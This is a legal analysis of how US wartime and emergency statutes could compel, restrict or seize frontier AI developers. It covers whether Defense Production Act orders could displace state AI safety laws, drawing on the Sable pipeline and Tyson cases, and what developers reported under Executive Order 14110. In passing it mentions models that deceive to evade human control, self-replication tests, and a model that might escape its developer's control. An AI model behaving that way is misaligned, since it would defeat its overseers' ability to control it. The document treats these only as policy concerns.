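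IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. A war with China would clearly qualify. The president could forbid a developer from selling access to its models in China, or to any foreign customer, and could freeze Chinese assets in the United States. Anyone who willfully violates such an order risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, far more than under the Act.

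In January 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department relied on IEEPA to propose that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any deal that could let one of them train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. The legal basis was an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign hacking in 2015. A wartime president might likewise be able to rely on an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one.

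IEEPA could also support safety requirements. The institute suggests the government might require a developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The Center for American Progress' *The White House* also lists IEEPA among the tools a president might use on AI, with the caution that each proposal needs further vetting.

IEEPA has two large gaps. The president could not use it to order an American developer to serve the Pentagon, because no foreign party would be involved. It also exempts personal communications, "information" and "informational materials". The institute is unsure whether a model's weights fall under those exceptions. If they do, the president could not use IEEPA to stop a developer from sending weights overseas, although the Commerce Department has separate powers over exports.

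Ball and Frazier (2026) are more sceptical. In *Kicking the Tires*, they argue that using IEEPA or the Communications Act to make American developers submit models for government review would require "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably reject. They were discussing a peacetime plan, and their objection has little force against a wartime ban on dealings with China, the kind of order Congress wrote IEEPA for. It has much more force if the president uses foreign sales as leverage over how a company builds models for Americans, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

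The Trading with the Enemy Act goes further, allowing the president in wartime to "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The president may also transfer foreign property to a federal agency, which can then use or sell it. The maximum criminal penalty for violating the act is a $1 million fine for a company and ten years in prison for an individual.

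The government might argue that it can compel a developer with foreign shareholders because the company is itself property in which foreigners have an interest. The developer would answer that its shareholders own shares, not its servers or model weights. Even if the government won, the transfer power covers only the foreigner's interest. Taking a Chinese investor's 2 percent stake, for example, would not give the government control of the company. IEEPA has a similar limit. Since 2001 it has let the president confiscate the property of foreign persons and countries that take part in hostilities against the United States, which would not include an American developer.

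### Closing or taking over communications

Section 606 of the Communications Act covers radio and wire networks. Under subsection (c), once the president proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he may close radio stations, or let a federal department use or control them in return for just compensation. He may do the same to any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

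The frequency range covers ordinary computers, whose processors run at a few gigahertz and leak some radiation. The Institute for Law & AI therefore thinks subsection (c) could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers that developers use, if the AI systems running on them can aid navigation. It doubts that courts would accept this reading and thinks the government is unlikely to try it.

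The history supports those doubts. Congress widened subsection (c) in 1951 so that the president could silence radio equipment that might help an enemy navigate. Aircraft do not navigate by a server's stray emissions, whatever software it runs. The institute also states that subsection (c) has never been used, which needs some qualification. On 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt issued an order that the Code lists under section 606, but it covered the use and control of radio stations, which have little in common with AI.

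Subsection (d), on wire communication, fits a data center better. It applies when the president proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States", so an ordinary emergency is not enough. The president may then close a wire facility or let a government department take it over. These powers last no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Cutting a data center's cable links would stop a developer from serving its customers. Taking over the building would be harder to justify, because most of the machines inside process information rather than carry it between other people.

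Section 606 lets the president shut down a service or run a network, but not order a company to train or alter a model. The penalties are small. A person faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. The maximums rise to 20 years and $20,000 for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Section 606 preserves the states' "lawful police regulations", meaning their ordinary laws for public health and safety, except where those laws affect the transmission of government communications. A developer whose equipment came under federal control might therefore still have to comply with state AI safety laws.

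### Compulsory orders to industry

The president can use section 18 of the Selective Service Act, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, without a war or an emergency. If he finds that prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials" is in the interest of national security, he may order them from anyone who operates a plant, mine or other facility that can produce them or that he thinks could readily be converted to do so. The U.S. Code still calls for him to consult the National Security Resources Board first, although the government abolished that board in 1953.

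The main restriction is that Congress must have authorized the procurement "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the former Atomic Energy Commission. A developer would argue that this excludes a commercial model with millions of civilian users. The government would reply that the restriction applies to the purchase, and that the Pentagon buys its copy or computing time only for the military. The phrase "articles or materials" is also a problem because it omits services, and most developers sell model access as a service.

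Orders above $25 million also require written notice to the two Armed Services Committees and a wait of 60 days while Congress is in session. Most orders for large amounts of computing would exceed that sum, so section 18 would be slow in the opening weeks of a war. During the wait, either chamber may block the order by resolution. The Supreme Court struck down such one-house vetoes in 1983, so it is unclear how much of the waiting rule a court would enforce.

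The industrial mobilization statute, section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (formerly section 2538), applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president, through the head of any department, order "necessary products or materials" from any person or manufacturing industry that usually makes them or could make them. The recipient must put the order ahead of every order placed under other authority, which on its face includes the highest-rated orders under the Defense Production Act. The statute has no spending threshold or waiting period.

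The words "when war is imminent" would help the government's case in an undeclared war. A company might persuade a judge that fighting without a declaration is not legally "war", but would struggle to argue that war was not at least imminent.

Section 4882 also omits services. An order for accelerators, or for servers with a model installed on them, would probably count as an order for products. Whether an order for a copy of the weights would count is arguable, and an order for continuous access to the developer's own machines looks like an order for a service. Title I of the Defense Production Act is much better suited to that kind of order.

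Both statutes allow up to three years in prison for a refusal, compared with one year under Title I. Section 18 also allows a fine of up to $50,000, while section 4882 uses the general federal scale of fines. Neither authorizes anything as elaborate as an allocation order. Section 18 does let the Defense Secretary require every steel producer to reserve a percentage of its output for military contractors, but Congress has added nothing similar for chips or computing.

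These laws matter most when the Act has lapsed. On 8 January 1991, during its Gulf War lapse, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under section 18. A president facing war with China during another lapse could do the same.

### Reaching a company's staff

None of these laws lets the government assign civilian engineers to a job, so it could seize a data center without being able to make anyone work there. Under the U.S. Code, induction into the armed forces ended after 1 July 1973, so Congress would have to authorize a new draft. The president can call up employees who are military reservists, but they would not necessarily stay at the company.

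The government has more power to remove people. In a declared war, the Alien Enemy Act lets the president "apprehend, restrain, secure, and remove" citizens of the enemy country aged 14 or over who have not become US citizens. He may also set lesser restrictions, as Woodrow Wilson did in the First World War when he barred enemy nationals from coming within half a mile of a munitions factory or military facility. A similar order could keep Chinese researchers away from data centers and laboratories. The Congressional Research Service describes the courts' power to review such measures as very limited. A developer that employs many Chinese citizens could lose part of its technical staff within days. If those employees worked on safety testing, that work would suffer.

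An engineer could resign over a military contract, but one who stayed and secretly sabotaged a military model might be prosecuted. During a war or national emergency, it is a crime to deliberately make war material defective to obstruct the war effort. That law might apply to an AI model if a court treated software as war material.

### Whether the government could take over a developer outright

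The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over a developer would therefore need a statute, and the Act no longer provides one. The other laws let the government take possession of facilities under certain conditions, but none lets it take the whole company, including its shares, model weights and employment contracts.

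Section 4882 is the most plausible route. It lets the president seize a plant if, during a war or when one is imminent, a company refuses to prioritize a department's order, make what was ordered, or supply it at a price the department head considers reasonable. The plant must be equipped, or readily convertible, to manufacture arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". Section 18 is similar, but it covers any "plant, mine, or other facility", which describes a data center better. It also allows seizure when a company merely fails to deliver on time.

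A developer could avoid seizure under section 4882 by accepting the order, perhaps under protest while asking a court to decide whether it was lawful. The seizure power is therefore mainly a threat to make developers comply. Refusing an order can also lead to three years in prison, which would make most executives hesitate.

Even if a developer refused an order, the government might not be able to seize the computers it uses, because many frontier developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies. The government can seize a plant only when the company that owns or operates it has refused an order. It would have to send the cloud company a separate order, and the company would probably comply, leaving no ground for seizure. Seizing the developer's own premises might yield little more than offices. Even if officials seized the machines, they would still need the passwords, software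 and expertise to run the model.

Another law that dates from the First World War, 50 U.S.C. 82, could allow a takeover without a company first refusing an order. In wartime it lets the president claim the output of factories that build ships or war material, and "requisition and take over" any factory or part of one. A judge could accept that a data center is a "factory" because it produces models, but Congress was thinking of shipyards and gun works, and a court might want clearer wording before it let the government take over a large technology company.

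The government would have to pay under any of these laws. If it took the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example, and a fair rent was $2 an hour for each, it would owe $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. If the president decided that $1 billion was enough, the owner could sue for the difference, but the amount it received in the meantime would depend on the statute. Under section 606, it would get 75 percent of the president's figure, or $750 million. Under 50 U.S.C. § 82, it would get only half, or $500 million. Section 18 and section 4882 provide for a "fair and just" rental without fixing an advance. A rental might not cover a developer's largest loss, the customers who moved to a competitor while the government had its machines.

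Section 18 keeps state and federal laws on employees' health, safety and security in force at a seized plant, but this would not cover a duty to test models or report incidents to the public. Section 4882 does not mention other laws, so the government and the developer would have to argue over which duties still applied.

Congress could remove most of these obstacles by restoring a general requisition power. It can act quickly in a crisis, as it did in 1941 when it declared war on Japan the same day Roosevelt asked. Until it restores that power, a president could seize some developers' buildings and machines on contestable grounds, but would need the company and its staff to cooperate to get much use from them.

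| Power | Trigger | Compel, forbid or seize | What it could do to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | National emergency over a foreign threat | Forbid; confiscate property of foreign attackers | Ban foreign sales, possibly excluding transfers of weights; freeze foreign investors' stakes |
| Trading with the Enemy Act | War, perhaps only a declared one | Compel or forbid dealings in property with a foreign interest; seize foreign property | Take over a foreign investor's stake |
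| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Proclaimed war, threat of war or national emergency | Forbid or seize | Close or take over radio equipment; reach data centers only on a strained reading |
| Communications Act, section 606(d) | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Forbid or seize | Cut or take over a data center's cable links |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Presidential finding | Compel; seize after refusal or failure | Order goods for the armed forces; take a data center |
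| Title 10, section 4882 | War or imminent war | Compel; seize after refusal | Order hardware and perhaps weights; take a plant, if a data center counts as one |
| 50 U.S.C. 82 | War | Compel or seize | Take over a data center, if it counts as a factory |
| Alien Enemy Act | Declared war, or an actual or threatened invasion or incursion | Restrict, detain or remove people | Keep Chinese nationals away from their work, or deport them |

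## The view that wartime orders would set civilian safety rules aside

A developer that accepted a wartime order would still have to obey state AI safety laws, which contain most of the binding civilian duties on frontier developers in the United States. Some people would expect those laws to give way. The argument has five steps:

1. In a war with China, the side that fields better AI sooner gains a large advantage, so the government will not tolerate avoidable delay.
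2. An order that the president issues under the Act has the force of federal law.
3. Federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption.
4. Section 707 of the Act shields a company from liability for what it does to comply with an order.
5. A developer under an order can therefore drop any state safety duty that slows the work, and many developers will.

The Trump administration makes the legal claims in steps 2 to 4, most fully in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026). This 3 March opinion concerns Sable Offshore, an oil company that wanted to restart a pipeline in California and asked for the order to free itself from state rules. In August a federal judge accepted much of the opinion's reasoning, and the Justice Department welcomed the result. In the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial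 oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026), Allan Marks, who teaches law at UCLA, warns that the ruling lays the groundwork for federal departments to "run roughshod over state environmental law".

These people were all talking about energy, so applying their reasoning to AI is an inference, though a fairly small one. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond points out in *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* that only one of the three provisions in the opinion is limited to energy.

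### Express and conflict preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places federal law above state law. An order can displace state law expressly, by listing the state rules that no longer apply, or by conflict, when a company cannot obey both the order and the state rule. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court held that a drug maker's state-law duty to strengthen the warning on its label gave way to its federal duty to leave the label alone.

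Conflict preemption requires an actual conflict between state and federal law; a possible one is not enough. Suppose the Pentagon orders a model on 1 April for delivery on 1 May. A developer that state law requires to publish a safety plan can do so and still deliver on time. But if state law forbids delivery until an outside auditor has spent 90 days examining the model, the developer cannot comply with both, and the order overrides the audit rule. An express preemption clause could remove both state requirements, if the Act lets the president write one.

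Courts also recognize a looser kind of conflict, in which a state law gets in the way of a federal purpose even though a company could comply with both state and federal law. The Office of Legal Counsel chose not to rely on this kind of conflict for Sable. Officials would probably need it, or an express clause, to free a developer from a state duty to publish or report, since such duties rarely prevent a developer from delivering what the government orders.

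Preemption applies only to state and local law. If Congress passed an AI safety statute, a president could not preempt it with an order, though a developer might claim that section 707 protected it from the statute's penalties.

### How the Office of Legal Counsel reached its conclusion

Federal agencies' regulations can displace state law if Congress has given the agencies the power to regulate. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that the president must be able to do the same with powers that Congress delegates to him. On this reasoning, Congress does not have to mention preemption as long as it authorizes him to direct what companies do, and the office thinks section 101 does that.

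In its most ambitious claim, the office argues that the president's power to allocate extends beyond dividing up what already exists. It reasons that he can also allocate "services", including the effort of production, so he can allocate productive capacity itself and order a company to produce. It adds that he could name the state regulations that no longer apply to the work and, if he found it necessary for national defense, instruct the company to disregard them. On this reading, a president could order a developer to train a new model and tell it which state safety laws to ignore.

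The office thinks the president could use the priority power in much the same way, by naming environmental rules that would delay the contracts he had put first. The last authority it relies on is section 101(c), the Act's separate power over energy.

The argument depends on Section 707, which the office treats as an express preemption provision. It reasons that if no one can punish a company for obeying an order, the company has a federal right to obey it. The office calls the Act "the Nation's necessity defense to state law" and compares it to the old rule that excuses a trespass committed to avert a public disaster.

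The comparison is strained because a necessity defense excuses someone after the event, whereas permits and audits determine whether a company may act in the first place. The office replies that regulation and lawsuits both exist to reduce harm, one beforehand and the other afterwards, so a law that displaces lawsuits also displaces regulation. But Congress mentioned only "damages or penalties" in section 707, not permits or injunctions that stop a company from acting.

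Sable also faced a consent decree, a settlement that a federal court had approved and could enforce. The office offered three ways around it:

- Section 707 would protect Sable from the decree's fines and from punishment for contempt of court, including imprisonment.
- The order would probably count as an event beyond the company's control, which the decree accepted as an excuse.
- The order could be a change of circumstances that required the court to modify the decree.

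The office also limited its conclusions. It took Sable's account of the facts as true without checking it. It declined to predict how far an unwritten order would reach and stressed that much would depend on the wording. It left open whether section 707, which covers acts that result even "indirectly" from compliance, makes conflict preemption easier to prove. Beveridge & Diamond's lawyers add that the office did not address federal environmental laws apart from the decree. The office's opinions also do not bind courts.

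### How the pipeline restarted

The pipeline ruptured near Refugio State Beach in Santa Barbara County on 19 May 2015 and released nearly 3,000 barrels of crude oil, some of which reached the Pacific, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Plains All American Pipeline L.P*. The owner, Plains, settled with the federal government and California in 2020. The consent decree required Plains to get permission from California's State Fire Marshal before restarting the pipeline.

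Sable later bought the pipeline and the offshore platforms that feed it. In October 2025 the Fire Marshal rejected its restart application. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026), the disputed rules would in effect have required repairs wherever corrosion reached 30 percent. Sable said it had repaired everything at 40 percent or more and accused the state of changing the rules while the company was under pressure to pay a creditor $750 million.

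On 12 December 2025 Sable's lawyers asked the Energy Secretary to order the company to operate, which it already wanted to do. Five days later the federal pipeline safety agency declared that the line was interstate and therefore under its jurisdiction, although it had handed oversight of the line to the state in 2016. The agency soon issued an emergency permit, as the Santa Barbara Independent's *Sable Offshore Wins Court Battle over Oil Pipelines* (2026) reported. The permit left the consent decree in place and did not give Sable the easement through a state park that the state had declined to renew.

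In February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Invoke Emergency Law for Offshore Oil Company Sable* (2026) describes the coming order as a "long-shot bid" to relieve the oil shortage that followed. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* cites fuel for West Coast military bases and California's reliance on oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. But NOTUS reported that the government was discussing the idea with Sable before the strikes, so the war gave officials a better justification for an order they were already considering.

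Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) on 13 March. It names Sable and the route, and requires the company to start transporting oil immediately, accept contracts up to the pipeline's capacity and report its volumes every month. Its findings rest on an energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 and do not mention Iran. The order has no end date, whereas Commerce's rules would require one for an allocation of accelerators. It also lists no state laws that Sable may ignore, although the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that naming them would "eliminate any doubt".

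Sable restarted the pipeline the next day, despite the consent decree and a preliminary injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*. California asked the court to enforce the decree and sued separately to challenge the order. Its complaint, the California Attorney General's *State of California v. Wright*, calls the order a "breathtaking power grab" that would let a Cabinet secretary override state pipeline law, the state's property rights and court orders.

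### What Judge Wilson decided

On 19 August 2026 Judge Stephen Wilson, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, ruled on four related cases. He held that the Defense Production Act "implicitly provides authority to preempt state law" (reported in Goldberg, 2026, *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*). He refused to suspend the order, and declared that California's parks department could not sue to stop Sable from operating the onshore pipeline under it. He accepted much of the administration's position, even though the order did not name any state law.

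He then rewrote the consent decree. The federal pipeline agency replaced the Fire Marshal as enforcer, but the state's conditions for running the pipeline after a restart stayed in force, as did the substance of a California pipeline safety law. Sable must still report to the state twice a year, and California can return to court if it finds a violation.

The ruling therefore only partly supports step 5 of the argument. Most of the written safety conditions survived, but California lost the power to refuse a restart and to enforce the conditions itself. Those losses matter because the state and the company disagreed about how much corrosion was acceptable, and the new enforcer had already approved what the state had rejected. If a court treated AI safety laws the same way, a developer might still have to report incidents, but to a federal agency that wanted the model delivered. A requirement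 to get state approval before release would be less likely to survive.

Wilson also fined Sable $1.449 million for restarting without the Fire Marshal's approval. The Columbia Gorge News reports that he counted every day from the restart to his ruling, all of them while the federal order was in force. The Office of Legal Counsel had said that section 707 would protect Sable from this kind of penalty.

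The fine would not deter many companies. It comes to roughly $9,100 a day over about 159 days, or 24 cents a barrel at the 38,000 barrels a day that Sable was selling in July. Wilson declined to order a shutdown because, in a passage that KEYT quotes, the federal agency had since authorized the restart and Sable was "no longer in violation". An AI developer in the same position might break a state rule, pay the fine and wait for the federal government to authorize what it had done.

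Another judge in the same court read the Act more narrowly. On 14 July, Judge Dolly Gee dismissed a suit by Sable against Santa Barbara County over permits. According to Goldberg, she found that the company had not identified any existing contracts or orders that would have to wait behind the ones the government had prioritized, so it could not claim that the permit denials kept it from complying. She did not decide whether the Act overrides state law, but her approach makes Title I mainly a power to change the order in which a company serves its customers, whereas Wilson's makes it a power to keep a business running when state regulators object. If Gee is right, the case for displacing AI safety rules is much weaker, because those rules are not customer orders that the government can move back in line.

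California appealed Wilson's decision to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's opening brief was due on 18 September and the government's response on 16 October. The experts Goldberg interviewed could not recall any federal appeals court ruling on whether the Act preempts state regulation of energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told him that no court had read the Act as broadly as Wilson did and that the government's interpretation deserves no deference.

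The Fire Marshal separately asked Wilson to reconsider. His office argues that the Pipeline Safety Act assigns pipelines within a single state to state regulators, so the court could not give a federal agency authority over this one. This argument is harder for the administration to defeat with preemption because the state is relying on an act of Congress. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the request as unresolved in November 2026.

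### How much section 707 protects

Section 707 bars liability for damages or penalties for any act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This supports the view that orders would set safety rules aside, because a developer that stopped following a state rule as soon as it received an order could still be protected for the months before the order was struck down. But the developer must show that its conduct resulted from compliance, and courts have disagreed about which kinds of claim Congress meant to bar.

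*Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976) is the most helpful precedent for companies. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets to Eastern late, partly because the government wanted military production to come first. Officials had often asked for this informally instead of issuing priority orders. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award, holding that the Act's protection applied even when officials had used informal pressure. A developer that cut off civilian customers after an urgent call from the Pentagon would cite this case.

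*Eastern* concerned a customer whose order had fallen behind the military's, which is the situation priority orders are meant to create. *Hercules v. United States* (1996) arose instead from illnesses that veterans blamed on Agent Orange, a herbicide that chemical companies had made for the armed forces under contracts the government compelled through the Act. The veterans sued the companies, which settled. Two of the companies, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse their share of the settlement.

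The Supreme Court refused to order reimbursement, holding that section 707 gives a company a defense against liability but does not promise that the government will cover what the company pays to others. A developer that settled with people harmed by its model could also go unreimbursed, even if the government had forced it to supply the model.

The Court did not decide how far the defense extends. The government had urged it to limit section 707 to claims by customers whose orders were delayed or displaced. In 1994 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court whose decision was under review, had also tied the protection to the effects of priorities and allocations. Thirty years later the government reads the section much more broadly, arguing that it can defeat environmental penalties and contempt of court. Wilson rejected the Federal Circuit's decision to the extent that it excludes all injury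 claims, because he found no such exception in the text.

The narrow reading would protect a developer from claims by a business customer who lost access to a model when the Pentagon took the computing capacity. It would not cover claims by someone injured by a model the developer had failed to test, or a state fine for concealing an incident. The broad reading might cover both, if the developer could prove that the order caused the failure.

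### Why the meat-plant order protected Tyson less

Trump used the Act for meat processing on 28 April 2020, when Covid-19 outbreaks were closing slaughterhouses. In his order, he found that meat and poultry met the conditions for controlling civilian supply and delegated the Title I powers over them to the Agriculture Secretary. He directed the Secretary to take appropriate action to keep processors operating in line with federal health guidance for their plants. The order did not name a company or set a production target.

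Tyson Foods relied on this order and other federal communications when workers and their families sued. *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* concerned workers who died after an outbreak at a plant in Waterloo, Iowa, and *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* concerned infections at plants in Texas. The families said Tyson had failed to take basic precautions. Tyson argued that federal courts should hear the cases because it had been acting under the direction of federal officers.

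The Eighth Circuit rejected that claim in *Buljic* in December 2021, as did the Fifth Circuit in *Glenn* in July 2022, and both sent the lawsuits back to state court. Most of the conduct at issue in Iowa came before Trump signed the order. The Fifth Circuit found that federal officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not commanded it to. The rulings decided which court should hear the cases and left open whether section 707 would defeat the families' claims.

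Two federal district courts were more favourable to the company, and the Office of Legal Counsel cites both of their rulings but neither appeals court decision. In *Reed v. Tyson Foods* (2021), a court in Tennessee held that state law had to yield because inconsistent state policies would frustrate the Act's purpose. In *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a court in Texas held that the president could use the allocation power to keep meat plants open and preempt state injury law. Six months later, in *Glenn*, the appeals court for Texas took a much narrower view of what the government had required, so *Johnson* is doubtful authority for the claim that Tyson was under orders.

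| | Meat plants, 2020 | Sable's pipeline, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the instruction | The Agriculture Secretary | Sable, by name |
| Required action | Steps to keep processors open, consistent with health guidance | Immediate transport of oil along a stated route |
| State law at issue | Injury claims over protection of workers | Approvals and property rights that blocked the restart |
| Could the company obey both? | Yes, by staying open and taking better precautions | Not while the state withheld approval |
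| Result | Two appeals courts rejected Tyson's claim to have acted under federal direction; two district courts favoured it on preemption | A district judge barred the parks department from blocking operation, but fined Sable |

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from how specific the orders were. Sable could cite a paragraph ordering it to move oil, while Tyson had to rely on an instruction to someone else. Even so, a more specific meat order might not have protected Tyson from every claim. An order to process a certain number of chickens a day would conflict with a state decision to close the plant, but not with a duty to provide masks, unless Tyson could show that providing them made the target impossible to meet.

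### How far an oil pipeline is a guide to AI

The best reason to take Sable seriously as a guide is that the general legal theory does not depend on oil. A Pentagon order for an AI model would also be more obviously connected to national defense than a commercial pipeline is. Judges tend to defer to the executive on military needs, and they would be ruling on this order during a war with China, a far graver emergency than an oil shortage.

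States might also have weaker legal grounds for enforcing their rules against AI developers than against energy companies. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Goldberg that the Act is not a "silver bullet" for energy companies, because states would keep the permitting powers that federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act give them. State AI safety laws generally don't rest on a federal statute of this kind.

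However, Wright relied on section 101(c) as well as the general powers, so an appeals court could uphold the pipeline order under section 101(c) without deciding how it affects other industries. The federal pipeline agency was also available to take over the state's safety conditions, but a judge who displaced state AI rules might find no federal regulator with equivalent duties, and so might hesitate to leave the public without any protection.

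More importantly, a pipeline either carries oil or does not, so a state's refusal to let it operate directly conflicts with a federal order to operate it. An AI developer can usually supply the Pentagon while still publishing safety plans and reporting incidents involving its public models. An order for a military model does not require the developer to release anything to civilians, so it gives the company little excuse for neglecting the safety rules that cover its civilian version.

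The developer would have a better excuse if the order took resources needed for safety work. In the hypothetical case of a developer with 100,000 accelerators, an allocation order takes half of them, and the developer could end all safety tests to limit the effect on its customers. It might argue that the loss of the tests resulted "indirectly" from compliance. A state would reply that the order left 50,000 accelerators, ten times what the tests needed, and that the company chose to use them for something else. The state has the better argument on those facts, because the order did not prevent the tests.

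Step 1 is also weaker than it looks when applied to testing. The developer in that example used 5,000 accelerators for tests and 60,000 for training, so moving all the test machines to training would increase training capacity by only about 8 percent. A waiting period before release could cause a much longer delay. Military commanders would want some tests themselves, because a model that fails in combat is no use to them. But tests for military reliability might not cover the risks to the public.

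An order would therefore be most likely to displace a safety rule if the rule made the order's deadline impossible to meet, or if the order named the rule and the courts accepted the administration's view of the Act. A company can ask the government for such an order. Sable's lawyers told officials which state requirements were in the way, and the company had its order 91 days after it asked. In a war, a developer that disliked a state audit could make the same request, and officials would have less time to check whether the audit was delaying anything.

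## The view that the same powers would carry safety requirements

Officials who can use an order to exempt a developer from a state audit can also use one to require a safety test. Some people think a president would do this if he came to fear the technology itself, mainly because the Act would be readily available. It is in force at least until 11 December, it covers every large developer in the country, and officials can issue demands under it within weeks, whereas Congress might take years to pass a safety law. They argue that a president who learned during a war that a new model might escape its developer's control would use the Act because he had no better option.

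*Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 Center for American Progress report by Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, argues that the government should use its existing powers without waiting for new legislation. It suggests that the National Security Council describe in advance how AI could cause an emergency and set criteria for when the president should act. A 2024 memorandum by the Institute for Law & AI ranks existing authorities by how useful they would probably be for overseeing frontier models, and puts the Defense Production Act first. But the Institute's short answer to whether existing law could support a full system of tracking and licensing is "no", and it regards the Act as a partial substitute.

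The best evidence for this view is that a president has already used the Act to get safety information from AI developers, in peacetime and without a vote in Congress.

### What developers had to report under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intention to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

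The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to do such tasks also counted. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

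Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- **Training:** current and planned work, and the physical and cyber protections around it.
- **Model weights:** who owned and possessed them, and how the company protected them.
- **Red-team tests**, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm: the results, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

The owner of a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

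The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that was ready, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require them to run those tests, so a company that had never tested its model for self-replication would have had no results to report. The section set no score that a model had to reach and gave Commerce no power to hold back a model that did badly.

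Commerce was to set the technical thresholds in consultation with other departments, and the order set temporary ones until then. A model met the threshold if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster met it if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

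The leading chips of 2023 could each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would need 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 of them to meet the threshold for clusters, as many as the developer in the earlier hypothetical owned. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, it would take about 29 days.

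Only companies with enormous resources could meet these reporting thresholds. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies likely to have to report.

### What Commerce collected

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies that officials had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Three days later Boak reported that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told him that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public". The survey could show officials what a company had found, but it did not let them stop the company from releasing a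 model that had tested badly.

The public knows little about how companies answered the survey. When Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, it confirmed in its notice that it had received information through the survey, but it named no company and gave no results. Section 705 of the Act bars officials from disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. Officials therefore probably learned more from the survey about companies' plans, hardware and security than about tests on models above that threshold, since few or no such models existed.

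The proposed rule would have turned the single survey into a quarterly routine:

1. A company would email Commerce each quarter if it planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or the acquisition of a qualifying cluster.
2. Commerce would send it questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and on anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.
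4. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

Commerce also proposed raising the network speed threshold for a qualifying cluster to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some clusters with slower links.

The reporting process was too slow to act as a checkpoint. A company's notice of 15 April would cover its plans up to 15 October. If Commerce sent questions the same day, the answers would be due on 15 May. The rule didn't require the company to wait, so it could have completed a month-long training run by then.

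*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on how governments could prepare to regulate AI, describes the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. This leaves out the follow-up questions. Commerce expected the companies to spend 5,000 hours a year in total, which would be 1,000 hours each if there were five. That is still very little for a frontier developer, and the companies do not seem to have minded much. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed that the government must handle them securely.

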